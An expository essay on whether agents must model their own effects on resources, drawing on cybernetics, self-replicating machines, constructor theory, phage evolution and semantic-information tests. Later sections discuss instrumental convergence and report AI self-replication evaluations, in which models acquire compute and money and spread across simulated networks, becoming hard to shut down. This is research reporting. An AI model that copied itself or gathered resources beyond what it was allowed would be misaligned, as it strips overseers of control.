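# Must an AI system that senses and acts on the world model its own effects on the resources it uses?

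## What the question asks

The question is whether a system that senses and acts on the world needs an internal model of how its actions affect its own resources. A resource is anything the system consumes or occupies in order to keep going or to act, such as food for an animal, or computing time and money for a software agent. Control theorists, theoretical biologists and AI researchers have long argued over the broader question of whether such a system needs an internal model of what its actions do. The idea of an internal model goes back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry a small-scale model of external reality in their heads. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of AI agents, still starts from Craik's proposal, and reports that researchers disagree about whether language models contain such a model.

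Suppose two water pumps share one solar-charged battery. The first runs on a timer for ten minutes every hour. The second has a voltmeter across the battery and runs whenever the reading is above 12 volts. The timer pump needs no information about the battery. If it drains the battery, it stops, and it starts again after the sun has recharged the battery.

The voltmeter pump's single reading depends on how much charge the battery holds and on what both the pump itself and the timer pump are doing, because a battery's voltage sags under load and recovers when the load stops. So the pump starts, pulls the voltage below 12 volts, cuts out, lets the voltage recover and starts again, over and over. An electrician would fix this by setting the pump to cut out at 11.8 volts and restart only at 12.6. The gap works because the electrician knew roughly how far the pump pulls the voltage down. Does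 the pump now contain a model of its own effect on the battery, or does only the electrician have one?

Engineers call the timer's arrangement open-loop control, in which the controller sends commands but gets no information about their results. The voltmeter pump uses closed-loop control, because the results of its running return to it as a reading and change what it does next. That return path is called feedback, and it does not guarantee good behaviour. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a founding paper of cybernetics, described a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots, gets a stronger signal from the other side, and swings wider each time until it misses.

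### The argument

The case for saying that the second kind of machine needs a model runs like this:

1. Access to resources is enough for a system to persist and to reproduce.
2. Acting toward an end requires sensing.
3. Acting reliably requires a model of what one's actions do.
4. For a system that depends on resources, what its actions do includes what they do to those resources.

A system that depends on resources and acts reliably toward a goal must model its own effects on those resources. "Own effects" means the changes that the system's actions cause in the world, including changes to its resources.

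Neyer (2022), in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, comes close to this argument while objecting to an earlier formal model of how an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would treat resources. In that model, the agent knows the whole universe, owns resources without being made of them, and its resources never decay. Neyer thinks these simplifications are harmless individually but misleading in combination. A real machine is made of chips, cables and cooling pumps that wear out, and it monitors them through sensors that also wear out. So it needs a map of what it does and doesn't depend on. If the map is wrong, the machine might mistake part of itself for free material and consume it. In a comment on the essay, Aaro Salosensaari adds the example of an AI that copies itself into every available data centre and is then stuck, because no free computing power is left and people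 are less able to produce more.

Two other commenters, Richard Ngo and Donald Hobson, weren't convinced. Ngo expects an AGI to be able to solve most of these problems. Hobson says a superintelligence will recognise that it needs electricity, and won't destroy the existing power plants before it has a better source. These are good objections to Neyer's forecast that such an AI would end up treating the agents around it gently. But they don't address the numbered argument, and Hobson even relies on its conclusion when he describes an AI that spares the power plants because it has a good model of what it depends on.

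The deduction doesn't depend on the first premise, which only distinguishes persistence (continuing to exist as the same kind of organised system over time) from action. The premise also slightly understates what persistence requires. According to *Instrumental convergence without agency*, an essay that borrows from a contested approach to physics called constructor theory, a self-maintaining system needs more than access to resources. It needs a stored recipe, an intake for resources with an outlet for waste, and some way to renew the parts that do the maintaining. But none of these requirements involves goals or decisions, so the contrast with action still holds.

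The classic source for the second premise is Rosenblueth and colleagues, who wrote that if a system is to attain a goal, "some signals from the goal are necessary at some time". A snake may strike at a frog too fast for its eyes to guide the movement once it has begun. The paper classifies this strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, which seems to conflict with its claim that all purposeful behaviour requires feedback. But the snake saw the frog before striking, so it did receive a signal from the goal at some time. The timer pump never senses anything, though whoever set the timer presumably looked at the sky. The premise looks safest if it allows the sensing to be done earlier or by someone else.

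Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that the true state of the world is usually hidden, so competent behaviour needs an internal belief about it. It also argues that a useful model has to predict how the world changes under intervention as well as which observations occur together. By contrast, the roboticist Rodney Brooks held that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from loops of perception and action with no internal representation.

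The 1943 paper "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" supports Brooks more than one might expect. It classes an amoeba's movement toward a source as feedback behaviour without prediction. A cat chasing a mouse does predict, since it runs to where the mouse will be, but it predicts only the mouse's movement. The next example, throwing a stone at a moving target, is the first in which the actor must foresee something it causes, the path of the stone. If that classification is right, much successful action doesn't require forecasting one's own effects.

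Premise 4 moves from "a model of what one's actions do" to "a model of what they do to one's resources". This step holds only if the effects on the resources are large enough, and come soon enough, to spoil the action if the system ignores them. A thermostat on mains power doesn't meet this condition, because the electricity it uses makes no measurable difference to the grid.

### The formal vocabulary

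A *state* is everything about the world at a given moment that affects what happens next. Three states might be enough for the battery: full, half and low. The pump receives only a voltage reading that depends on the state.

A *policy* is the rule that determines what a system does from what it has sensed and any goal it has. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)$, the probability of action $a_t$ given the history $h_t$ of observations and actions and the task $g$. The repaired pump's policy is to run if the reading is above 12.6 volts, or if the pump is already running and the reading is above 11.8 volts. This policy depends on history because, at 12.2 volts, the pump runs only if it was already running.

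A *transition probability*, $P_{ss'}(a)$, is the chance that the world goes from state $s$ to state $s'$ if the system takes action $a$. Suppose the pump's battery is at half charge. An hour of pumping leaves it low with probability 0.7, and an hour of idling does so with probability 0.1. The difference of 0.6 is the pump's own effect on its battery over that hour.

*Mutual information* measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another: $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$, where $H$ is uncertainty. If the battery is low on half of all mornings and a pump starts only on the other half, the pump's indicator lamp carries one bit about the battery. If the pump instead starts on a coin toss, its lamp carries zero bits at the moment of the toss. By evening the lamp carries some information, because running the pump has drained the battery, so mutual information alone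 doesn't distinguish sensing the battery from acting on it.

### What counts as a model

Zhu calls the term "world model" surprisingly ambiguous, and notes that people have used it for video generators, learned simulators and even plain policies. For this argument, it helps to distinguish three things.

An *attributed model* is one that an outside observer can consistently ascribe to a system, whatever is inside it. For example, an observer can read a thermostat's "heater on" state as the belief that the room is cool and its "heater off" state as the belief that the room is warm. Those beliefs will change with each temperature reading much as a sensible person's would. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved that an observer can ascribe beliefs in a similar way to any successful regulator, meaning any system that keeps some quantity within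 a wanted range. Their result covers even a doorstop, whose single ascribed belief never changes. An earlier paper on the same method, *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021), pointed out that one system may admit several interpretations and that its dynamics alone don't settle which is correct.

A *recoverable model* is a predictive model that someone can compute from a system's policy, whether or not the system consults one. For example, a network might be trained to play a board game under many different victory conditions, choosing each move from the position and the goal without looking ahead. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that if such a policy is competent at enough multi-step goals, its environment's transition probabilities can be computed, within a known error, from its choices between alternative goals. As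 the paper makes explicit, this proves that the policy encodes the information but doesn't establish how the policy uses it. Recovering a model is still a much stronger result than attributing beliefs and desires to a system, because the recovered probabilities have to be roughly right about the world. The paper notes that one may be able to fit beliefs and desires even to a policy that acts at random, which reveals nothing about what the system has learned.

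A *used model* is a prediction inside the system of what its actions will do, which it uses to choose among them. A chess planner has one. For each legal move it considers, it generates the resulting position and the possible replies, scores the results, and then plays the move with the best score. Corrupting the part that generates positions changes the planner's choices.

The chess planner also gives a reason for caution about premise 4. It uses up a resource, the time on its clock, but its search through positions may not represent that time at all. Programmers can handle the clock with a separate rule, such as "use a fortieth of the remaining time on this move". So a system can use an excellent model of its effects on the board but no model of its effects on its remaining time.

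The question also leaves open what the system must model. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a model that predicts observations from actions, one that predicts the agent's actions from its observations, and one that predicts the course of the two coupled together. These models can differ greatly in size. In the paper's example, one action resets a hidden bit at random, another holds it fixed, and the observations are noisy. Predicting what follows from any sequence of actions takes infinitely many model states, because each further hold brings new evidence about the same bit. But if the controller never holds the bit more than twice in a row, a finite model can predict the course of the coupled system.

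In the pump example, the coupled model might forecast the battery's charge for the whole day if the pump runs as usual, but not how much charge an extra hour of pumping would use. Modeling the system's own effects means predicting what that extra hour would do to the battery. That prediction belongs to the environment model, which covers actions the system doesn't normally take.

### What "must" can mean

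The conclusion might be true by definition. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. If a heater were rewired to cool the room, its thermostat would keep switching it as before, so the thermostat is not an agent by this definition. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Similarly, a trained policy that no longer learns generally doesn't count as an agent on its own, although the training process counts as part of one.

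On that definition, every agent is sensitive to its own effects, but showing that it also models them takes further argument. Other definitions give different results. Among the alternatives Kenton and colleagues list, one of Ngo's requires planning, so an agent must by definition use something very like a model. Another requires only that part of the universe move predictably toward a small set of target configurations, which can happen without any model. The results of formal tests of agency also depend on which definition they use.

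"Must" can also mean that a system needs such a model to exceed a given level of performance on given tasks. Theorems can settle the question in this sense, but only for the tasks and performance standard they specify. Richens and colleagues prove that a model of the environment can be recovered from the policy of an agent competent at multi-step goals. They also prove that an optimal policy for goals that end with the next step need not determine any of the transition probabilities.

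The claim that a system must model its own effects can also be a prediction about what design, training or evolution will tend to produce. The essay *Selection Theorems* proposes a research programme on which kinds of agent will be selected for by natural selection, machine-learning training or economic profitability across broad classes of environments. This prediction can be true when the claim about performance is false, and vice versa. Engineers may include a model that the job doesn't strictly need because it makes the machine easier to build, and evolution may produce a rule of thumb where a forecast would have worked better.

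Whether the voltmeter pump must model its effect on its battery depends on which of these readings is used. By the definition in *Discovering Agents*, the pump alone is not an agent, so a claim about all agents covers it only when it is considered together with its electrician. Two thresholds are enough to stop the battery going flat. If the job is instead to fill a tank in one uninterrupted run, whether to start now depends on whether the charge will last, so something has to relate an hour's pumping to the charge it uses. That could be a forecast inside the pump or a higher starting voltage that somebody worked out in advance. A manufacturer's choice between them may depend on the price of a microprocessor. An observer can ascribe a model even to the two-threshold pump, but nobody could compute the battery's transition probabilities from the thresholds, and nothing in the pump makes a prediction.

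## Persisting and reproducing without acting

The argument's first premise is that a system can persist and reproduce with only access to resources. Flames, hurricanes, crystals, viruses and computer worms all persist, reproduce or do both, though what does the copying differs greatly from one to another.

| | What it consumes | What it passes on | What does the copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flame | Fuel and oxygen | Nothing specific | Heat, which starts the same reaction in nearby fuel |
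| Hurricane | Heat from warm seawater | Nothing | Nothing |
| Crystal | Molecules from a solution or melt | The arrangement of its molecules | Its own surface, where new molecules settle into the pattern |
| Virus | A host cell's materials and energy | Its genes | Largely the host cell's machinery |
| Computer worm | Computing time, memory, network capacity | Its code | The computers that run the code |

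A flame keeps its form while the gas in it constantly changes, and it can start other flames. But the new flames inherit nothing from it. When a match lights a candle, for example, the new flame gets its size and colour from the candle.

A hurricane makes no copies, so it bears only on persistence. It runs on heat from warm seawater, and its winds stir colder water up to the surface. A hurricane that stays over one patch of sea for too long can weaken itself this way. That is a large and fast effect on its own resource, and nothing in the storm forecasts it. (Whether the storm nevertheless uses information about the sea is a separate matter, and one proposed test is to scramble the correlations between the two and see if the storm dies sooner.)

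A growing crystal passes on its structure, because each layer is a template for the next. Marletto (2014), in *Constructor Theory of Life*, classes crystals as crude replicators, whose copying is too inaccurate to need any special explanation. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe a measure by Adams and Lipson that treats replication as a property of a system and its environment together. It compares how much of the system is later found in an environment where it was present at the start with how much is found in one where it was absent. A seed crystal therefore scores low if the solution would soon have crystallised without it.

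Viruses and worms depend on their environment much more heavily, because they need copying machinery that something else built. This fits premise 1 only if a cell's machinery counts as a resource, which it does on the broad definition used here, since the virus occupies it.

The worm is the most awkward of the five cases because it may well sense things as it spreads. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) defines a worm as a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without human input. The worm that Robert Morris released in 1988 could check whether a machine already had a copy. Morris programmed it to ignore the answer one time in seven, and it spread very successfully until copies piled up and made many machines too slow to use. So the worm overloaded the machines it ran on even though it could detect its own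 copies.

### Von Neumann's machine

Could a machine reproduce without borrowing a copier? The mathematician John von Neumann, in *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave in 1948, showed how it could. He imagined a machine in a reservoir where large numbers of loose parts are floating. About a dozen kinds of part are enough. The machine has three components:

- A, the constructor, builds any machine whose description someone puts into it.
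- B, the copier, duplicates any description. Von Neumann calls it "nothing more subtle than a 'reproducer'", like a device that reads one punched tape and punches another.
- C, the controller, runs the other two in a fixed order. It makes A build the machine described, makes B copy the description, inserts the copy into the new machine and turns the new machine loose.

A, B and C together form D. Von Neumann labels a description of D $I_D$. Adding $I_D$ to D gives the full machine, $E = D + I_D$. When E runs, A reads $I_D$ and builds a second D. B copies $I_D$, and C puts the copy into the second D, which makes it a second E.

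In von Neumann's design, A interprets the description and B copies it without interpreting it. $I_D$ therefore has to describe only D, which already exists when the copy is inserted. This avoids the infinite regress that would follow if the description had to contain a description of itself.

No part of von Neumann's machine predicts whether what it builds will work. Component A builds whatever the description specifies. Von Neumann also considers a longer description, $I_{D+F}$, which makes the machine build an extra device F along with each copy of itself. An accidental change to the F part of this description alters the by-product but lets the machine keep reproducing, while a change to the D part usually ends the line of copies. No component tests either change beforehand.

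$I_D$ is in a sense a model, since it completely describes how the machine is put together, but it doesn't describe how building another one will affect the reservoir. Building also seems to be a kind of acting, and A seems to need some way to tell a wire from a motor to pick up the right one. Self-construction therefore probably needs some sensing, which von Neumann leaves inside A, but it doesn't need a forecast of its effects on the reservoir.

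This design depends heavily on its reservoir. Freitas and Merkle measure how well a supply suits a replicator by dividing a part's share of the supply by its share of the replicator. Suppose the reservoir holds 1,000 parts, 100 of them motors, and each machine consists of ten parts, three of them motors. The ratio for motors is 10% divided by 30%, or about 0.33. If every machine builds one copy per round, there are 32 machines after five rounds. The 31 new ones contain 93 motors, leaving seven among the 690 loose parts and lowering the ratio to about 0.03. In the sixth round all 32 machines start building, but at most two can finish. If seven different machines pick up one motor each, none of them finishes. An engineer could have predicted this, but the machines keep building as before until they stall.

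### What upkeep requires

Von Neumann showed that a constructor, a copier and a description are enough for self-reproduction. Marletto argues that accurate self-reproduction can't happen any other way under "no-design laws", meaning laws of physics that don't already contain designs for living things. Her argument uses constructor theory, which states the laws of physics in terms of which transformations are possible and which are impossible.

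Her example is a car factory. Nature doesn't supply anything that turns ore into cars, so the factory must work through small steps, each simple enough to need no design of its own. It also needs a recipe that specifies which steps to take and when. The machinery carries out the recipe "blindly", one step at a time, and could equally well follow a different one.

All machinery wears out, so a factory that lasts must renew both the machinery and the recipe. If making a new recipe required another recipe, that one would require yet another, and so on without end, so the factory has to copy the recipe piece by piece without interpreting it. Copying errors build up unless something corrects them. Correction requires a recipe written in discrete symbols, because if every value in a continuous range were legitimate, there would be no way to detect a slightly wrong value.

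Applied to a self-reproducer, this gives two phases. With $R$ for the recipe, $V$ for the machinery (Marletto's "vehicle"), $N$ for raw materials and $W$ for waste:

- Copying: $(R, N) \rightarrow (R, R, W)$
- Building, under the control of $R$: $N \rightarrow (V, W)$

In a bacterium, enzymes copy the DNA, and ribosomes use its instructions to build the daughter cell's proteins. Error correction involves a kind of feedback, but the comparison is made only after the fact. The car factory checks whether a fitted door is where the recipe specifies, and corrects it if not. Marletto describes the information in the recipe as knowledge without a knowing subject.

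*Tests of constructor theory* (2026) restates her result and proposes experiments on it. These experiments could test the link between life and this kind of knowledge, but they wouldn't directly verify the whole theory.

The constructor-theory essay on instrumental convergence starts from Marletto's result. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as staying in existence, acquiring resources and keeping their goals unchanged. According to the essay, this thesis mixes a claim about what any self-maintaining system must have with a claim about what a clever agent would choose, which needs a theory of choice.

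For the first claim, the essay treats upkeep as a task that turns a degraded system and resources into a working system and waste. The essay's three requirements (recipe, intake and outlet, renewal) are what it takes to repeat this task. Renewal is needed because the part that does the upkeep can perform only so many jobs in a row unaided. For the system to last longer than that, something must shield, repair or replace that part.

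A bacterium passes this checklist, as would an artificial general intelligence that ran its own factories. Each has something corresponding to self-preservation, resource acquisition and a stable goal, though the bacterium's don't come from planning. The author concludes that physics forces these features on anything that maintains itself. But physics only forces such a system to take in resources. Taking up sugar from a solution doesn't make a bacterium stockpile it or stop other bacteria from getting any. Showing that a system will also have a strategy for getting more requires a further argument about how it selects its behaviour, and the author agrees that persistence alone doesn't lead to adversarial action.

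The author proposes a finer index to tell such systems apart. It counts the different sets of future tasks that a system must keep open at its maintenance checkpoints. This might separate plain self-repair from something more flexible, but it counts options, and a system can have many without representing any of them.

The author acknowledges that the theorems mostly come from existing constructor theory, that the essay omits the full mathematics, and that many physicists doubt constructor theory makes clear new predictions. The author also admits that "persistent systems need resources, memory and upkeep" sounds too obvious to be worth stating, and that the whole analysis could be badly wrong. The case for premise 1 depends little on the theory being right, because bacteria, DNA and ribosomes already show that a stored recipe and blind machinery can keep something going.

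### Model weights as scaffolded reproducers

The same essay's author thinks today's AI already belongs to a self-maintaining system, one made up of people and machines together. The weights (the numbers that a neural network learns in training) are part of its recipe, and people do most of the upkeep. Biology has a vocabulary for things that reproduce with this much help. *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents*, a forum essay, borrows it from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who distinguishes three types:

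- A simple reproducer can reproduce by itself and has no parts that could do so. The standard example is a bacterium.
- A collective reproducer can reproduce by itself and does have parts that could, like an animal made of cells.
- A scaffolded reproducer reproduces only by means of machinery that isn't its own, like a gene or a virus.

Godfrey-Smith presents these as idealised types with many cases in between. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, have moved part of the way from simple to scaffolded.

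A file of model weights is almost entirely scaffolded, meaning that it relies on things outside itself to persist and be copied. A person clicks a download link, one computer sends the file, another writes it to disk, and a power company supplies both with electricity. An open-weights model may spread to many disks because people find it useful. When the network runs, it might be able to predict many things, including how much disk space it takes up, but the file can be copied without the network ever running.

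If the network instead runs as an agent and issues the copy command itself, its own processing helps cause the copy, but the chips and electricity still come from elsewhere. By Marletto's strict definition this wouldn't be self-reproduction either, because she requires raw materials that contain no ready-made constructor for the thing being reproduced. A building full of working computers is a ready-made constructor for copies of a file. An AI that met her standard would have to make its own chips and the machines that make them.

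The forum essay extends the scheme from reproduction to agency. A scaffolded agent would be something that achieves its goals only by relying on "agentic machinery" that isn't its own. Its author thinks a person with a hammer might count as one. But the person has hands and a brain that can find and use many different tools, whereas a virus drifts until it happens to meet the one kind of cell it fits. The author wonders whether something so incomplete should be called an "agent", and suggests "scaffolded optimizer" as a more cautious name.

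### Selection in place of foresight

A virus that uses up its hosts dies out with them, but a virus doesn't need to represent its host supply to avoid this. Work on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, shows how selection can keep viruses from using up their hosts.

Suppose a fast phage wipes out a colony at 1,000 cells and produces 50 new phages from each cell, or 50,000 in all. A slower phage lets the colony grow to 100,000 cells first and produces 5 million. If each type has its own colony, the slow phage leaves a hundred times as many descendants. If they share a colony, the fast phage destroys it at 1,000 cells, before the slow one can benefit from further growth.

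*Social Bacteriophages* describes the two types as prudent and "rapacious". Within a mixed group, the rapacious phages outcompete the prudent ones. But groups that contain them do worse in the long run than groups of prudent phages, so restraint can evolve where phages don't travel far and mostly meet their relatives. *Challenges in predicting the evolutionary maintenance of a phage transgene* makes the same point about engineered phages. Designers might want a phage that kills bacteria fast, but growth in separate patches would favour slower ones.

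Depletion can also change what selection favours without any patches. *Spatial Structure, Transmission Modes and the Evolution of Viral Exploitation Strategies* describes an earlier experiment by the same researchers with the phage λ in well-mixed cultures. More virulent strains did better early in the epidemic, when uninfected bacteria were plentiful. As the infection spread and uninfected bacteria became scarce, selection turned toward latent strains. The phages changed which strains did well by depleting their own resource, and no individual phage had to register this. An observer could say that the lineage has a model of its hosts, in line with the claim that whatever persists has one, but this would be an attributed model, and the system contains no used model.

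Differences in growth can even hold an environment steady. *Synthetic Ecosystems* describes Daisyworld, an imaginary planet where black daisies absorb sunlight and white ones reflect it. The black daisies grow better in cool conditions and warm the planet, while the white ones grow better in hot conditions and cool it. Maull and colleagues have proposed a version with two kinds of microbe. One produces acid and grows better in alkaline conditions, while the other produces a base and grows better in acid conditions, so the mixture regulates its own acidity.

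All this depends on organisms changing their surroundings in ways that help them. *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions* reports on two bacteria that both make their surroundings more alkaline. *Corynebacterium ammoniagenes* prefers alkaline conditions, so a dense enough population helps itself. *Pseudomonas veronii*, though also a product of natural selection, prefers acidic conditions, and its populations can change their surroundings so much that they die out. When the researchers slowed the change by adding ten times as much of a chemical buffer, *P. veronii* survived.

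*Prisoner's Dilemma in Cancer Metabolism* finds a similar outcome, which it calls evolutionary suicide, in a mathematical model of a tumour. Some of the tumour's cells use a wasteful form of metabolism that releases lactic acid. The cell population grows at first, but once the acid-producing cells make up about 10% of it, under the parameter values chosen, the acid kills cells faster than they can divide.

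So selection can substitute for a model, but only where there are many individuals that vary, the population structure rewards restraint, and the surroundings stay similar enough that traits that helped earlier individuals survive still help. Selection also yields information only through failures. A species of phage can survive the loss of most of its colonies, but a company with one expensive robot would want to avoid learning about battery depletion through the robot's failure.

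### The substrate-needs argument

Some AI safety researchers think selection would govern advanced machines too, whatever their designers intended. Their argument, known as substrate-needs convergence, concerns AI that can maintain and replace all of its own hardware. Such a system would have a huge number of parts, which would vary because the system keeps learning new code and no two pieces of hardware are exactly alike. Variants whose effects on the world help them last and spread would become more common. Over time, the whole system would drift toward creating conditions that suit machinery but may not suit people, even if no human or AI wanted that outcome.

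The main reply is that selection needs variation, and digital copying can remove nearly all of it. If each stored bit has a 1% chance of flipping, keeping three copies and taking the majority value cuts the chance of a wrong bit to about 3 in 10,000. Five copies cut it to about 1 in 100,000, and better codes achieve the same reliability with far fewer extra bits. Marletto's theorem lends some support, since her vehicle is rebuilt from the recipe each time, so a defect in one vehicle doesn't pass to the next. Critics add that a single AI has no competitors, and that it could run something like an immune system against parts that begin to multiply independently.

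Defenders of the argument answer that one AI can still contain many semi-independent parts, and that such parts can harm the whole, as cancer cells harm the body. They also point out that checking individual bits won't detect a harmful program whose bits are all correct.

The reply about copying seems strong against random noise but much weaker against learning. An error-correcting code preserves whatever the system last wrote, but a system that learns rewrites its own recipe on purpose, so the tenth version could differ a lot from the first even if every copy were perfect. The main question seems to be whether the immune system would work, and one critic conceded that this may depend on whether an AI can predict or control its own future changes indefinitely. If so, a self-sustaining machine could persist for a while without modelling its own effects, but it would need such a model to stay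 the kind of machine its designers built. No one knows how long the drift would take, though both sides thought the risk might be tolerable if it took long enough.

### AI systems that copy themselves

No machinery can yet replace all its own hardware, but AI agents can copy themselves onto existing computers, at least in tests. In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that covers obtaining resources and model weights, replicating onto new computers and persisting there. They found that the five leading models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded on many of the components. The benchmark tests the components separately. AISI says a model that fails some of them probably can't replicate on its own, but passing them all wouldn't guarantee that it can.

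AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that in the third quarter of 2025, models were best at obtaining computing power and money, but struggled with the separate skills of replicating onto a computer and keeping access to it. Success on AISI's simplified replication tests rose from under 5% in 2023 to more than 60% by mid-2025, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*. AISI considered replication in the real world unlikely at that point.

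Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* covers a 2026 study of the whole self-replication sequence. Within twelve months, the success rate rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's leading models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's.

In October 2026 Zhou and Freeman, at Anthropic, reported on much smaller models, which can run on cheap household devices. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps in copying themselves but made mistakes when combining them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the larger open-weights model GLM-5.2 completed the whole sequence in simplified tests and reached all eight machines of a simulated network in four out of five trials. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match it by the end of the year. They thought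 a small model that copied itself would spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling over days, and would be hard to shut down because it would have no central off switch.

Gregory Kurtzer, the chief executive of the software company CIQ, objected that the experiment was set up to succeed. The researchers' software launched the models, the instructions told them to spread, and the target machines didn't ask for a password. The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) likewise notes that the simplified tests left out some security steps. These objections are reasons not to treat the results as a forecast of what a model would do unprompted outside a test. They are weaker evidence against the finding that a model told to spread through a poorly secured network can do so.

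Generations of an AI system can differ even when their weights are copied exactly, which bears on the dispute about variation. Nolan reports that when earlier copies could pass information on to later ones, success at a setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

Unlike a downloaded file or von Neumann's machine, these agents have to find out what they are dealing with, because nobody has prepared their surroundings for them. Zhou and Freeman point out that an AI replicator could work out how to use an unfamiliar device, which ordinary malware can't do. But a model's success rate at copying itself doesn't show whether it anticipated the load its copies would put on a machine, or whether, like Morris's worm, it would keep adding copies until the machine was too slow to use.

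## Tests that separate an agent from a system that merely uses resources

A hurricane and a bacterium both keep their form by taking in energy, but only the bacterium usually counts as an agent. Researchers have proposed two formal tests for this distinction. In the scrambling test, a researcher scrambles the information a system has about its surroundings and checks whether this shortens the time the system lasts. In the adaptation test, a researcher changes how the system's behaviour affects the world and checks whether the system changes its behaviour in response. The two tests can give different results for the same system, and neither was designed to detect a model.

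### Scrambling what a system knows

A rock's warm side carries information about where the sun is, but the rock does not use it. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) calls any such correlation syntactic information, and defines semantic information as the part of it that a system needs to keep existing.

To measure this, a researcher chooses a system, an environment, a period of time $\tau$ and a measure of viability, meaning how well the system is managing to stay in existence. The researcher then compares two histories. In one, everything runs normally. In the other, each system starts out paired with an environment drawn at random, so that its state no longer matches its surroundings, and the same physics takes over from there. The *value of information* is the difference in viability at the end:

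$$\Delta V = V_{\text{actual}}(\tau) - V_{\text{scrambled}}(\tau)$$

Kolchinsky and Wolpert give three examples:

- **A rock, over one year.** Swapping rocks between fields doesn't make them crumble any sooner, so the value of information is very low.
- **A hurricane, over one hour.** Suppose hurricanes change places, but each still ends up between a warm ocean and a cool atmosphere. An hour later they are about as intact as they would have been anyway. The value is low again.
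- **A food-caching bird, over one year.** The bird has hidden food and remembers where. In a randomly chosen forest its memories are useless and it is more likely to die, so the value is high.

The hurricane is the most useful of these examples for the argument about resources, because it uses resources without needing information about them. A rock lasts because almost nothing happens to it, whereas a hurricane needs a constant supply of energy. Even so, a match between the hurricane's state and the details of its surroundings does little to help it last.

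The value of information can also be negative. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would live longer if it sensed nothing.

Only some of what a system knows may affect its viability. To find out how much does, a researcher gradually merges states of the environment so that the system can't tell them apart. The amount of semantic information is the smallest number of bits that leaves viability unchanged. Kolchinsky and Wolpert work this out for an agent in the middle of a row of five places, one of which contains food. Knowing which one takes $\log_2 5$, or about 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat anything within one place of itself, so it only needs to know whether the food is far left, far right or close by, which takes about 1.37 bits. The other 0.95 bits are meaningless in this technical sense.

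A few bits of information can gain a system far more energy than it takes to acquire them. In another example, a hamburger containing a million joules is in one of two places, and the system has time to visit only one. Learning which place takes at least about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature, the physical minimum for one bit. Without that bit, the system has to guess, and it misses out on half a million joules on average.

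All this concerns information the system has at the start. For information it gains later, Kolchinsky and Wolpert use *transfer entropy*, $I(X_{t+1}; Y_t \mid X_t)$. This is how much the environment's present state $Y_t$ reveals about the system's next state $X_{t+1}$, beyond what the system's present state $X_t$ already reveals. Unlike mutual information, it has a direction. By evening, the lamp on the pump that starts on a coin toss carries some information about the battery. But as long as the battery can still run the pump, the transfer entropy from battery to pump is zero, because the next toss doesn't depend on the charge.

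The researcher can also scramble in only one direction, blurring what flows from the environment to the system while leaving alone the way the system acts on the environment. So a system that depletes its food supply will still do so in the scrambled run. The test can therefore be applied to systems with large effects on their own resources, although its best-known application leaves those effects out.

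### A forager with a failing sensor

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, tried the test on a simulated forager. The forager moves at constant speed across a square field, burns fuel at a constant rate, and dies when its fuel runs out. Food appears at random places and decays if nothing eats it. When food comes within the sensing radius $R$, the forager turns and travels straight toward it. It collects any food within a smaller radius $r$.

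The researchers scrambled the information by adding noise to the sensor. At noise level $\eta$, the forager's heading is off by a random angle of up to $180\eta$ degrees either way. At level zero the sensor is perfect, and at level one the forager sets off in a random direction. Each detection supplies $\log_2(1/\eta)$ bits. They measured viability as the forager's expected lifetime, estimated from 10,000 runs at each of 200 noise levels.

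Up to a certain level, noise made almost no difference to how long the foragers lived. Beyond it, lifetimes dropped sharply. The position of this threshold follows from simple geometry. A forager that aims slightly wrong still gets its food if its path passes within $r$ of it. For food at the edge of sensing range, that is guaranteed only if the angle of error is no more than $\arcsin(r/R)$, which gives

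$$\eta_c = \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{r}{R}$$

If the forager can sense twice as far as it can reach, for example, it can be wrong about direction by up to 30 degrees, which is a noise level of one sixth, or about 2.6 bits per detection. More precision only shortens the path a little. The forager's speed and metabolism don't appear in the formula, and the threshold stayed the same when the forager searched in other ways, including random walks.

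Speed affects the value of the information. At an upper speed, $v^*$, a forager finds, on average, one item of food by chance for each item it burns. The expected lifetime of a forager with a useless sensor is the time its starting fuel would last, divided by $1 - v/v^*$. At half the upper speed, the expected lifetime is twice the time the starting fuel would last, and it grows without limit as the speed approaches $v^*$. So in a rich enough environment, a system that moves about and feeds itself doesn't need to sense its food.

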